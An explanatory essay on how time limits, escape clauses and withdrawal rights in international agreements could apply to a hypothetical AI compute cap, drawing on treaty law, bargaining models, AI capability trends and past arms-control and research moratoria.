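# Escape clauses, sunset provisions and withdrawal rights in agreements on fast-moving technology

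## What are time limits, escape clauses and withdrawal rights?

International agreements often let the parties change, suspend or end their commitments through provisions such as time limits, renegotiation clauses, escape clauses and withdrawal rights. These provisions matter a great deal for fast-moving technology, because negotiators must set limits on the technology before anyone knows what it will do a few years later.

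Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI system with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs). This kind of limit is called a compute threshold. Their experts believe that the systems they fear would take about 10^27 FLOP. Eighteen months later, a laboratory publishes a training method that needs a hundredth of the computation. The feared system now takes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what the agreement allows, so a company in either country can build it without breaking any rule. A change like this, in what AI systems can do or in the resources needed to build them, is called a capability surprise if the parties did not foresee it. The cap still burdens both states but now gives them very little protection. The "final clauses" at the end of the agreement determine what either government may lawfully do about it.

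### What each provision lets a party do

If the agreement has a sunset provision, the government can wait. Such a clause ends an agreement, or part of it, on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. With a two-year term, the two states would have six months to go, after which either could refuse to renew on the old terms. International commodity agreements work this way. As the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, noted in 2001, their initial terms typically run for five to seven years, and then the members have to negotiate again. (Investment lawyers use the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, as in the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. For them a sunset clause goes on protecting existing investments after a state has left.)

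A renegotiation clause obliges the parties to meet and reconsider the terms, but not to agree on new ones. They meet either on a set date or after a trigger, which is an event or measurement they named in advance. If one state wants to cut the cap to 10^24 FLOP and the other refuses, the existing cap stays in force.

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation, on stated conditions, while staying in the agreement. For example, one of the two states might suspend the cap for a year but keep admitting inspectors and reporting its large training runs. Koremenos and her co-authors call this adaptive flexibility because it isolates one problem and leaves the rest of the agreement unchanged. They contrast it with the transformative flexibility of sunset and renegotiation clauses, which reopen the whole agreement to negotiation.

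A withdrawal right lets a party leave altogether, usually after a notice period between announcing its withdrawal and being free of its obligations. An agreement with many members normally continues when one leaves, but a two-party agreement ends. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer reports a study of 142 treaties, most of them bilateral. Sixty percent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months, and few clauses require a state to justify its decision. Some bar withdrawal for the first few years, or allow it only at fixed intervals or after a particular event. A twelve-month notice period would keep the hypothetical cap in place for another year, two-thirds of the time the cap took to become obsolete.

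Reservations are similar, but a state makes them when it joins an agreement, to exclude or alter a term as it applies to itself. The state therefore has to know at the outset which term will cause it problems, and a capability surprise is by definition unforeseen.

States can also simply violate an agreement. Helfer counts noncompliance among the informal kinds of flexibility and cites scholars who consider it a useful safety valve in some cases. In practice, it differs greatly from using an escape clause, where a state announces what it is doing, accepts conditions and still owes the obligation once the suspension ends. A state that cheats doesn't have to do any of this, and the other states find out only if their monitoring works.

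### When the agreement is silent

If the two states wrote nothing about ending their agreement, the default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 54, a party may leave in line with the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no clause on ending or leaving may withdraw only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

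There is no agreement on which treaties imply a right to leave. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* traces the wording of Article 56 to a disagreement within the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the convention. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that treaties silent on withdrawal should last until all the parties agreed to end them, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock preferred to list the kinds of treaty a state could or could not leave. His 1963 draft allowed withdrawal from trade treaties and alliances but kept boundary settlements and disarmament treaties in force indefinitely. The final text adopted neither approach and mentions only the parties' intention and the treaty's "nature". An AI cap looks more like a disarmament treaty than a trade treaty, so a state trying to leave one that was silent on withdrawal would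 probably start from a weak position.

When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not do so under this rule. The drafters had included exit clauses in related human rights treaties of the same period, so they had left one out of the covenant deliberately. A state whose exit fails remains a party and may be in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

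Article 60 lets states respond to another party's material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more parties, ending it requires the unanimous agreement of all the others, although a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of everyone else, any innocent party may suspend its own performance. A cap on a technology race could well be such a treaty. Article 60 does not apply in the invented case, because nobody has broken the cap.

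Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may rely on a fundamental change of circumstances to terminate or withdraw from a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state may not rely on a change that its own breach caused.

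The conditions are hard to meet. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 amid domestic criticism, and in May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end six days later. Its grounds included political upheaval, the project's falling profitability and advances in environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice, in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), held by eleven votes to four that the announcement had not ended the treaty. The judges did not consider the new environmental knowledge "completely unforeseen", and three articles of the treaty already allowed the parties to take such knowledge into account. The judges also found that lower profits had not radically transformed Hungary's obligations.

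The court also rejected Hungary's other arguments. It accepted that necessity can excuse a failure to perform, but held that the treaty then lies dormant and the duty revives once the necessity has passed. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty by diverting the river, but not until October 1992, so Hungary could not base its May notice of termination on that breach. The court also held that breaches by both sides did not end the treaty.

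A state that pleaded Article 62 against the obsolete compute cap would face the same two obstacles. First, AI negotiators know that training methods improve, and a preamble about rapid progress or a clause providing for annual reviews would be evidence that the parties foresaw this general kind of change. The state could answer that nobody foresaw a hundredfold saving, but the court's wording gives that argument little support. Second, the state would have to show that its obligations had been transformed, when its duty not to train above 10^26 FLOP is the same as when it signed and only the benefit of the cap has shrunk. Negotiators who prepare for surprises therefore weaken this general plea, so they need to write the remedy into the agreement.

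### Why the parties comply at all

No court can make a powerful state halt a training run, so complying has to be in the state's own interest. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better over many rounds if neither cheats. The numbers below are illustrative, with State A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B keeps the cap | B cheats |
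|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round A does better by cheating whatever B does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1. Now let the game repeat, and let each state keep the cap until the other cheats and then cheat for ever after. Write δ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the cap is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the cap is at least as good when

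δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In general, cooperation can be sustained if the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating alone, R the payoff when both comply and P the payoff when both cheat. Koremenos and colleagues use this minimum discount factor to measure how severe an enforcement problem is. They stress that it depends on the issue, not on how patient any particular government is.

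A capability surprise can move that minimum in two ways. Suppose the new method makes a secret violation far more valuable, and T rises from 5 to 9. The minimum becomes 6/8, or 0.75. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.6 complied last year and will cheat this year, though neither has become any less patient. It makes no difference if the extra temptation lasts only one round, because one round is all a cheater needs. (Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled how an escape clause that is costly to use can carry an agreement through such a round.)

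The surprise may instead make the cap worthless, as in the invented case. If R falls from 3 to 0.5, the minimum is 4.5/4, which is more than 1, so the agreement cannot last however patient the states are. Both would now do better without the cap, getting 1 each, and better still with a new cap that restored the old 3. A state that leaves openly in this situation takes nothing from its partner. That is hard to say of a state that leaves because T has risen, though the two withdrawals can look much the same from the outside.

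The model also assumes that there will be a next round and that each side can see what the other did in the last one. Koremenos and colleagues exclude crises in which immediate incentives outweigh any later consequences, and they note that enforcement becomes the overriding problem in arms control if a first strike could paralyse the opponent. An AI lead that no rival could ever close would have a similar effect, because the threat of future punishment would no longer deter anyone.

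### Uncertainty and the case for flexibility

States can be uncertain at once about what others are doing, what others want, and what will follow from everyone's actions, including their own. Koremenos and colleagues call the third kind uncertainty about the state of the world, and an example is not knowing how much a future training method will save. Not knowing whether the other side is already using the method in secret is uncertainty about behaviour. They are clear that flexibility provisions do nothing to reduce uncertainty about behaviour, which takes monitoring to reduce.

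A well-known conjecture is that agreements become more flexible as uncertainty about the state of the world increases. A rigid agreement may lock a risk-averse government into burdens it did not expect, but refusing to sign means giving up the gains from cooperation. When uncertainty is high, such a government will stay out of a rigid agreement if the expected gains are small, but if they are larger, it will sign if it can adjust the terms after a shock. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, adds that uncertainty is a major reason why states renege, so they should renege less on agreements designed to accommodate it.

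Flexibility also has drawbacks in this account. Renegotiation takes time, a member can use it to hold out for a larger share, and governments tend to read escape clauses more broadly than the drafters meant. These problems grow with membership, so, on the same account, agreements with many parties are likely to be less flexible. By that logic, two states could reopen an AI cap more often than a hundred could.

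These are conjectures, not formally derived results. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, observes that research in this tradition has relied heavily on institutional outcomes to test its models. A flexible treaty on an uncertain subject fits the conjecture, but the text alone cannot show that the negotiators made it flexible because of uncertainty.

### Too easy or too hard

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. It lets a state leave with little loss if the agreement turns out badly, so more states join, and they may accept deeper commitments. But if exit is too easy once the agreement is in force, states leave, or threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners see less reason to invest in complying. If exit is too hard, the parties may never reach an agreement, or they may violate it on a large scale when compliance becomes unexpectedly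 burdensome.

Both failures could happen to the two states and their cap. If they can leave on thirty days' notice, each will keep spare data centres ready in case the other goes. If the agreement forbids withdrawal for ten years, one of them may refuse to sign. If both sign, then in month eighteen each has a motive to break the cap secretly, because it has no lawful way to respond.

Negotiators can trade one provision against another. An agreement that lasts only two years has less need for a generous escape clause, and one that is easy to leave has less need for a short term. It is hard to judge from the text alone how strictly an agreement binds states in practice. Helfer, in *IL/IR Symposium*, warns that informal practices may loosen a treaty with few formal exits, while reputation, unequal power or habit may keep states from using the exits a treaty gives them.

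## How long should an agreement run before it must be renegotiated?

With six-month terms, the two states in the invented case would have had to renegotiate their compute cap in the same month that the new training method made it useless. They would have negotiated it three times by then, and each time both would have wondered whether the other meant to sign again. Frequent renegotiation keeps the terms up to date, but it takes time, and the prospect of it changes how states behave while the agreement is in force.

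### Learning who gains

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, treats an agreement as an "experience good", the economists' name for something whose quality people discover only by using it. In the paper's model, two states expect to gain from cooperating but don't know how the gains will be divided. They care about the future and dislike risk. They start with the same beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Writing a treaty that provided for every contingency would take too many resources. Negotiating also takes resources, and a state loses something by breaking a promise.

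The simplest version of the model has two periods. Each state names the division of the gains it wants, and the talks end unless these match. The states then choose between one agreement covering both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. The results of the first period depend on chance, and both states observe them. Under the long agreement, a state that has done badly must either accept the result or renege, which is costly and leads to new talks anyway. Under the short agreements, the states use the first-period results to restore the division they originally intended.

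The parties may draw the wrong lesson from an agreement's results, because results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Koremenos calls this variation "noise". If a country's exports fall in the first year of a trade deal, the cause may be the deal or a recession.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement is worth 10 a year and two states mean to split it equally, but one will get 8 and the other 2, and nobody knows which. Assume each state values a payoff at its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. An even chance of 8 or 2 is then worth the same as a certain 4.5, so a renegotiation that restores 5 each is worthwhile if it costs each state less than 0.5.

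| Payoffs without a reset | What the first year's results reveal | Most that each state would pay for a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 2 | who gained, with certainty | 0.50 |
| 9 or 1 | who gained, with certainty | 1.00 |
| 8 or 2 | who gained, but wrongly one time in four | 0.04 |
| 8 or 2 | nothing | 0 |

Widening the gap between winner and loser doubles the value of a reset, but noise in the evidence nearly eliminates it. When the evidence is wrong one time in four, the states are willing to shift only 1.5 from the apparent winner to the apparent loser, and sometimes they take it from the state that was already losing. Koremenos derives both effects in general, showing that greater uncertainty about the division favours a limited term with renegotiation and that greater noise counts against it.

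In the fuller version of the model, which has an infinite horizon, states choose between an indefinite agreement and a finite one followed by an indefinite one, and they choose when to renegotiate. Waiting gives them better evidence but prolongs the unlucky party's losses. Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which had a limited first term and regular review conferences. Governments were unsure how the treaty would affect their security, their economies and, in Europe, political integration. Some of these worries faded with experience, and the fear about European integration proved groundless.

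Two of the model's assumptions fit a limit on AI badly. The first is that uncertainty shrinks over time, which is why the second agreement can be permanent. With AI, each new training method can change who gains from a cap, so three years' experience may be a poor guide to the fourth. The second is that renegotiation reflects new information but not changes in bargaining power, whereas a state that has pulled ahead in AI will use its lead to demand better terms.

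The point about noise does apply here. If a rival's progress appears to slow, the cap may be working, or the rival may be short of chips or hiding its best systems. Good monitoring helps distinguish these explanations, which makes a short term more useful. It also makes cheating riskier.

Learning can also end an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements (2025)* models two parties who can quit at any time without penalty and are unsure how disputes over unclear wording will be decided. Both must be optimistic for the agreement to begin, and it ends once either becomes pessimistic enough. A scheduled renegotiation gives the parties a chance to adjust the terms before that happens.

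### Recurring shocks and the coffee agreements

Koremenos later moved from a learning model to an insurance model. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) considers events outside the parties' control that change what each gets from the agreement after signing. A fixed term limits how long a state can be stuck with a bad result. The model therefore predicts that states will use fixed terms more when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are costly. These hypotheses are derived formally, unlike the conjectures about flexibility that she published with Lipson and Snidal, and they were strongly supported in a random sample of agreements from the four main areas of international relations. The insurance model suits AI better than the learning model because it doesn't require the uncertainty to go away.

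The fixed-term International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee, and the importing countries agreed to police them. Koremenos (2019) recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the exporters disagreed over the quota shares, which also determined their votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted room to expand. In her view, the dispute would have been intractable without a limited term. Every exporter could accept the 1962 shares for a few years, knowing that the next agreement would reflect new conditions.

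The members changed the distribution of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement. The fixed term probably also helped bring in the United States. Washington disliked cartels but feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks the United States would quite likely have refused an indefinite commitment.

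Koremenos wrote this account in reply to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had treated the survival of agreements as a sign of how seriously states meant them. She argues that most agreements are designed to have a finite term, and that the better measure is how long cooperation lasts across a series of agreements. The United States and Taiwan, for instance, made four food-aid agreements up to 1967. The approved goods and total value changed from one to the next, and the conditions became more precise.

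The coffee case is good evidence that a series of short agreements can outlast a change in the balance of power, but weaker evidence that it can outlast an unexpected jump in capability. African production was already growing in 1962, so the exporters could guess the direction of the shift and prepare for it, and Brazil's share took two decades to fall by 8.4 percentage points. A country that did badly under one coffee agreement could also hope to recover under the next, while a state that fell far behind in AI during a two-year agreement might not be able to catch up.

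### Why a long horizon can delay the first agreement

The coffee exporters' quarrel over shares is an example of a general problem. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages, in which states first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the one they chose. Earlier theorists had concentrated on the second stage, where a longer horizon makes cheating less attractive. Fearon showed that a longer horizon can also make it harder for states to reach an agreement in the first place.

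Suppose that only two deals are possible and each state prefers a different one. Both wait for the other to give in, and both bear the cost of having no agreement in the meantime. A longer horizon makes winning more valuable, because the winner enjoys the better deal for longer. It also makes waiting cheaper, since a state that values next year almost as much as this one loses little by settling a year later. Both therefore hold out longer. If the dispute does not end at once, the average delay is

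(x − y) / (ρ[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the first state's shares of the gains under the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the states' yearly losses without an agreement, and ρ is their yearly discount rate. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both losses are 5 and ρ is 10 percent. The average delay is then one year, with a 63 percent chance of agreement within that year. If ρ falls to 5 percent, so the states value the future more, the average delay doubles to two years. These figures describe the slowest equilibrium, and in others the states settle sooner.

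Fearon's result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can offer any compromise and each knows how much delay would hurt the other, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know this, the models' predictions conflict, and in some models a state still holds out to show that it can withstand delay. Fearon therefore predicts long stalemates only in some cases.

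He extends the argument to temporary gains. Central banks coordinating to stabilise a currency expect to finish soon, so they have little reason to spend months fighting over how to divide the gains. On average, states agree faster when the benefits of cooperation last for a shorter time.

A short term does not always make an AI agreement easier to sign. Fearon's limit is the date when the gains from cooperation run out, which can be long after a treaty expires. A short term lowers the stakes only if the next negotiation starts afresh, as the coffee exporters could believe it would. Two AI powers might instead expect the first cap to set a precedent, or fear that a lead gained in the first term would be permanent. They would then bargain as hard over a one-year deal as over a ten-year one.

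Fearon's model also shows why it matters to correct a deal that has become lopsided. Let a be a state's yearly payoff from cheating while its partner complies, z its yearly payoff from the agreement, c its yearly loss once both cheat, and Δ the time its partner takes to detect and answer a violation. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the state complies as long as

ρΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

If a = 2 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.69 when the state gets half the gains (z = 0.5). If a surprise cuts its share to 0.1, the right-hand side drops to 0.46, and the agreement holds only if monitoring catches violations within about two-thirds of the time previously allowed. Renegotiation can restore the balance, but a state that would lose little without the agreement can hold out for better terms. That state is also the most willing to cheat if the terms disappoint it.

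Fearon supports his emphasis on bargaining with case studies of arms, trade and finance negotiations, where settling who would back down was often at least as hard as preventing cheating. He acknowledges a selection effect, because states that expect any deal to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously, so their fear of cheating leaves little trace in the record of negotiations. Instead, they make vague agreements or hold talks about how to monitor.

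### What states do before the next talks

*Climate Contracts* (2012) and *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016), both by the economist Bård Harstad, model countries that emit greenhouse gases and invest in clean technology between negotiations. An agreement can set emission quotas but can't dictate investment. A country with plenty of clean technology can cut emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others will press it to accept a tighter quota. Countries foresee this and invest less. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and in Harstad's models it can make a short agreement worse than none. His remedies are a longer term, which delays the next negotiation, and tighter quotas, which make clean technology more valuable to the country that has it.

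In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), Marco Battaglini and Harstad found that the same problem can encourage countries to join. In their model, only a large group commits to a long agreement. If a country stays out, the remaining countries sign short agreements and invest less, so the outsider can't count on benefiting from their effort. The threat of short agreements can therefore draw members in, but only if the remaining members would prefer short agreements once a country had left.

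The hold-up problem applies to AI when an investment makes restraint easier. A state might develop tools for verifying what runs in a data centre, or build an industry around models below the cap. If its partners then demand a lower cap because the state can now bear it, the state will regret the investment. A longer term protects the state from such demands for a while.

Climate models leave out a second kind of investment that matters for AI. A state can prepare for the talks to fail by stockpiling chips or doing research that the cap does not cover. This shortens its breakout time, which is how long it would need after it stopped complying to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. By Fearon's reasoning, the state then loses less if there is no agreement, and the state that loses less tends to get the deal it prefers. Short terms may therefore reward preparing to abandon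 an AI agreement, while discouraging the investments that make it easier to keep. This follows from combining Fearon's and Harstad's results, though neither tested the combination.

### The last round

A fixed end date can also undermine cooperation from the start. If both states know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, both will cheat in it, because neither can be punished afterward. Since they will cheat in the last round whatever happens before, nothing deters them from cheating in the round before that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the states never cooperate.

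The possibility of renewal changes this. Suppose each term lasts one round and the parties renew it with probability r. Let G be the gain per round when both comply, compared with both cheating, and let B be the extra gain from cheating on a partner that complies. Complying is worth G/(1 − δr), where δ is the discount factor. Cheating brings G + B once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when

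δr ≥ B/(G + B)

In the payoff table for the invented cap, G is 3 − 1 = 2 and B is 5 − 3 = 2, so δr must be at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of renewal must be at least 0.56. Two states that put that chance at 50 percent will cheat now, although both would be better off if the agreement continued.

With longer terms, the parties can keep cooperating at a lower chance of renewal. Under five-round terms, the temptation to cheat is greatest in the fifth round, but renewal then brings five more rounds of cooperation instead of one. The last column of the table assumes the surprise that raises the payoff to a party that cheats alone from 5 to 9, which makes B equal to 6.

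| Length of term | Chance of renewal needed if B = 2 | Chance of renewal needed if B = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Five rounds | 0.23 | 0.55 |

After the surprise, an agreement with one-round terms survives only if both sides are fairly confident of renewal, and their confidence is likely to be low then. Doubt about renewal can also make renewal less likely. If one government hears the other's legislature attack the agreement, it may decide that renewal is less likely and cheat before the term ends, which gives the other side a reason not to renew.

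Fearon thinks the last-round problem matters little in practice, because it disappears under small changes to the game, such as when at least one player is unsure which round is the last. This is a fair objection to the prediction of complete unravelling, since governments know when a sunset provision takes effect but seldom know for certain that their partners will refuse to renew. But the requirement on r remains, and it is harder to meet when terms are short. The calculation also assumes that cooperation is worth 2 in every round. A five-round term loses its advantage if the cap becomes useless in the second round and nobody can change it until the fifth.

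### What a term means at AI's pace

How soon a cap could become useless depends on how fast AI changes. One common measure is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own.

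*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table shows how much an unrestrained rival's time horizon would grow during one term of an agreement at each rate.

| Length of term | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
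|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 months | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

Negotiators who had chosen a three-year term based on the older trend would have expected a 35-fold increase and might instead face a 1,000-fold one. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models already have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Over five years, a term already under discussion for AI, the faster pace would multiply the horizon by about 100,000, which is better treated as a sign of the limits of extrapolation than as a forecast.

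All of these numbers extrapolate from a past trend, and that trend changed during the period they draw on. An effective limit would also slow the trend, at least among the states that complied, so the table is most relevant to a state that is outside the agreement or cheating on a large scale. The table does not show when a compute cap would become obsolete. That depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs, which may fall faster or slower than time horizons rise.

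There is also some doubt about what the measure captures. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and can be scored automatically. Models do worse on messier work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard steps. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But the irregularity lies between about 2 and 30 minutes, well below the horizons of current models, so it casts more doubt on the early trend than on its continuation.

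Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, raises a more serious objection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A constant gap would not affect the table, which shows only growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If that holds more widely, agreements would go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had published less than the other two, and a few months at one company are a short record. Even so, negotiators would do better to plan for a range of speeds than for one doubling time.

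None of the models gives a term in months, but combined with these growth rates they rule out some choices. In Fearon's example the average negotiation takes a year, during which an unrestrained rival's horizon would grow tenfold at the current pace. Two states that chose one-year terms might spend all of each term negotiating the next, with little confidence in renewal throughout. If they chose five years and fixed every number in the text, they would almost certainly end up enforcing a cap that experts on both sides considered out of date. A term of about two years looks like a reasonable compromise if nothing can change before it ends, but it would still leave the parties exposed to a surprise like the one in the invented case. They could reasonably choose a much longer term if the technical limits could change while the agreement stayed in force.

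## What happened when earlier time-limited bans and pauses ran out?

When time-limited agreements have reached the end of their term, states have renewed them, let them lapse, replaced them with permanent rules, or kept to them informally after they expired. In one case, states left a ban formally in force for more than a century after it had stopped mattering.

### Bans that lapsed or broke down

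At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed that for five years they would not drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or similar new craft. The delegates had first considered a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it. Balloons of the time drifted with the wind, so their bombs could fall on anyone. Crozier argued that a later craft that could be steered might hit military targets accurately and shorten wars.

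The ban lapsed in 1905, because the next conference did not meet until 1907. By then airships could steer and aeroplanes could fly. The conference renewed the ban until the close of a third peace conference, but Germany, France, Russia and Japan did not sign, and the text applied only to wars in which all the belligerents were parties. The First World War prevented the third conference from meeting, so the ban is formally still in force. Crozier's time limit worked as he intended, in that governments reconsidered the ban once they knew more about the technology. But they had learned that aircraft would be useful in war, and most of the powers that expected to build them saw no reason to renew it.

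The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 also began with a short term. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October 1958 while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a test ban in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too. The three governments signed nothing and agreed on no inspections. At the end of 1959, when the American commitment was about to run out, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised not to test unless the West did. The moratorium then had no end date, and it held for another twenty months.

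In July 1961, as the crisis over Berlin grew, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for tests in the autumn. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and set off the first explosion two days later. More than fifty followed in about two months, including the largest in history, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Secret preparation had given the Soviet Union a lead of several months in atmospheric testing, and the Geneva talks had produced nothing either side could fall back on.

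New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, ended much more formally. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties could extend it once, by up to five years, and did so in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same.

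New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If there was such a deal, it did not produce negotiations. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), writes that President Trump turned down Putin's offer and that Washington wanted a new kind of arms control that included China. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but negotiations had not begun by December. Kimball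 considers the promise far too weak, and points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

Both governments had kept to the treaty's central limits for years, and one of them wanted to continue. But they had already used the only extension, so the limits could continue only if both governments signed a new agreement or made matching promises. A government that simply wanted a better deal could therefore let the treaty expire by doing nothing.

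### Pauses that ended in rules

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research and resumed it under new rules. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or spread genes from tumour viruses. So that the pause could end, they also asked for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and an international meeting early the next year.

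About 140 participants met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed to lift most of the pause and match the precautions to the danger of each experiment. Low-risk work would be done in ordinary laboratories, and riskier work behind stronger physical barriers, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They advised against the most dangerous experiments. These provisional rules held until June 1976, when the NIH issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as experience showed that the worst fears had not come true.

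The pause on "gain-of-function" research took much longer to end. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked a biosecurity advisory board to recommend a policy and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, but set no date for funding to resume. The pause first stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would review such experiments before funding them.

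Under the new rules, few proposals ever reached the panel, and critics thought the definition left out too much. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House missed that deadline, and the suspension remained in place. Like the first pause a decade earlier, it had no fixed end.

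In both cases someone was responsible for writing the rules, and researchers who wanted to resume work had a reason to help. The funder could also enforce the rules by withholding money. Rival states have no common funder, so these pauses are better evidence about how to use the time during a pause than about how to make governments comply.

### A permanent treaty and a moratorium that failed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. It required the parties to hold a conference twenty-five years later and decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, without the option of letting it expire immediately.

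The nuclear powers and their allies wanted to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Several non-aligned states preferred renewable 25-year terms, because a permanent treaty would leave them less leverage over the nuclear powers, which had promised to pursue disarmament. Permanence clearly had a majority by the time the conference met in New York in the spring of 1995, but the conference president, Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, avoided a vote by assembling a package. Under it, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted disarmament goals, a stronger review system and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

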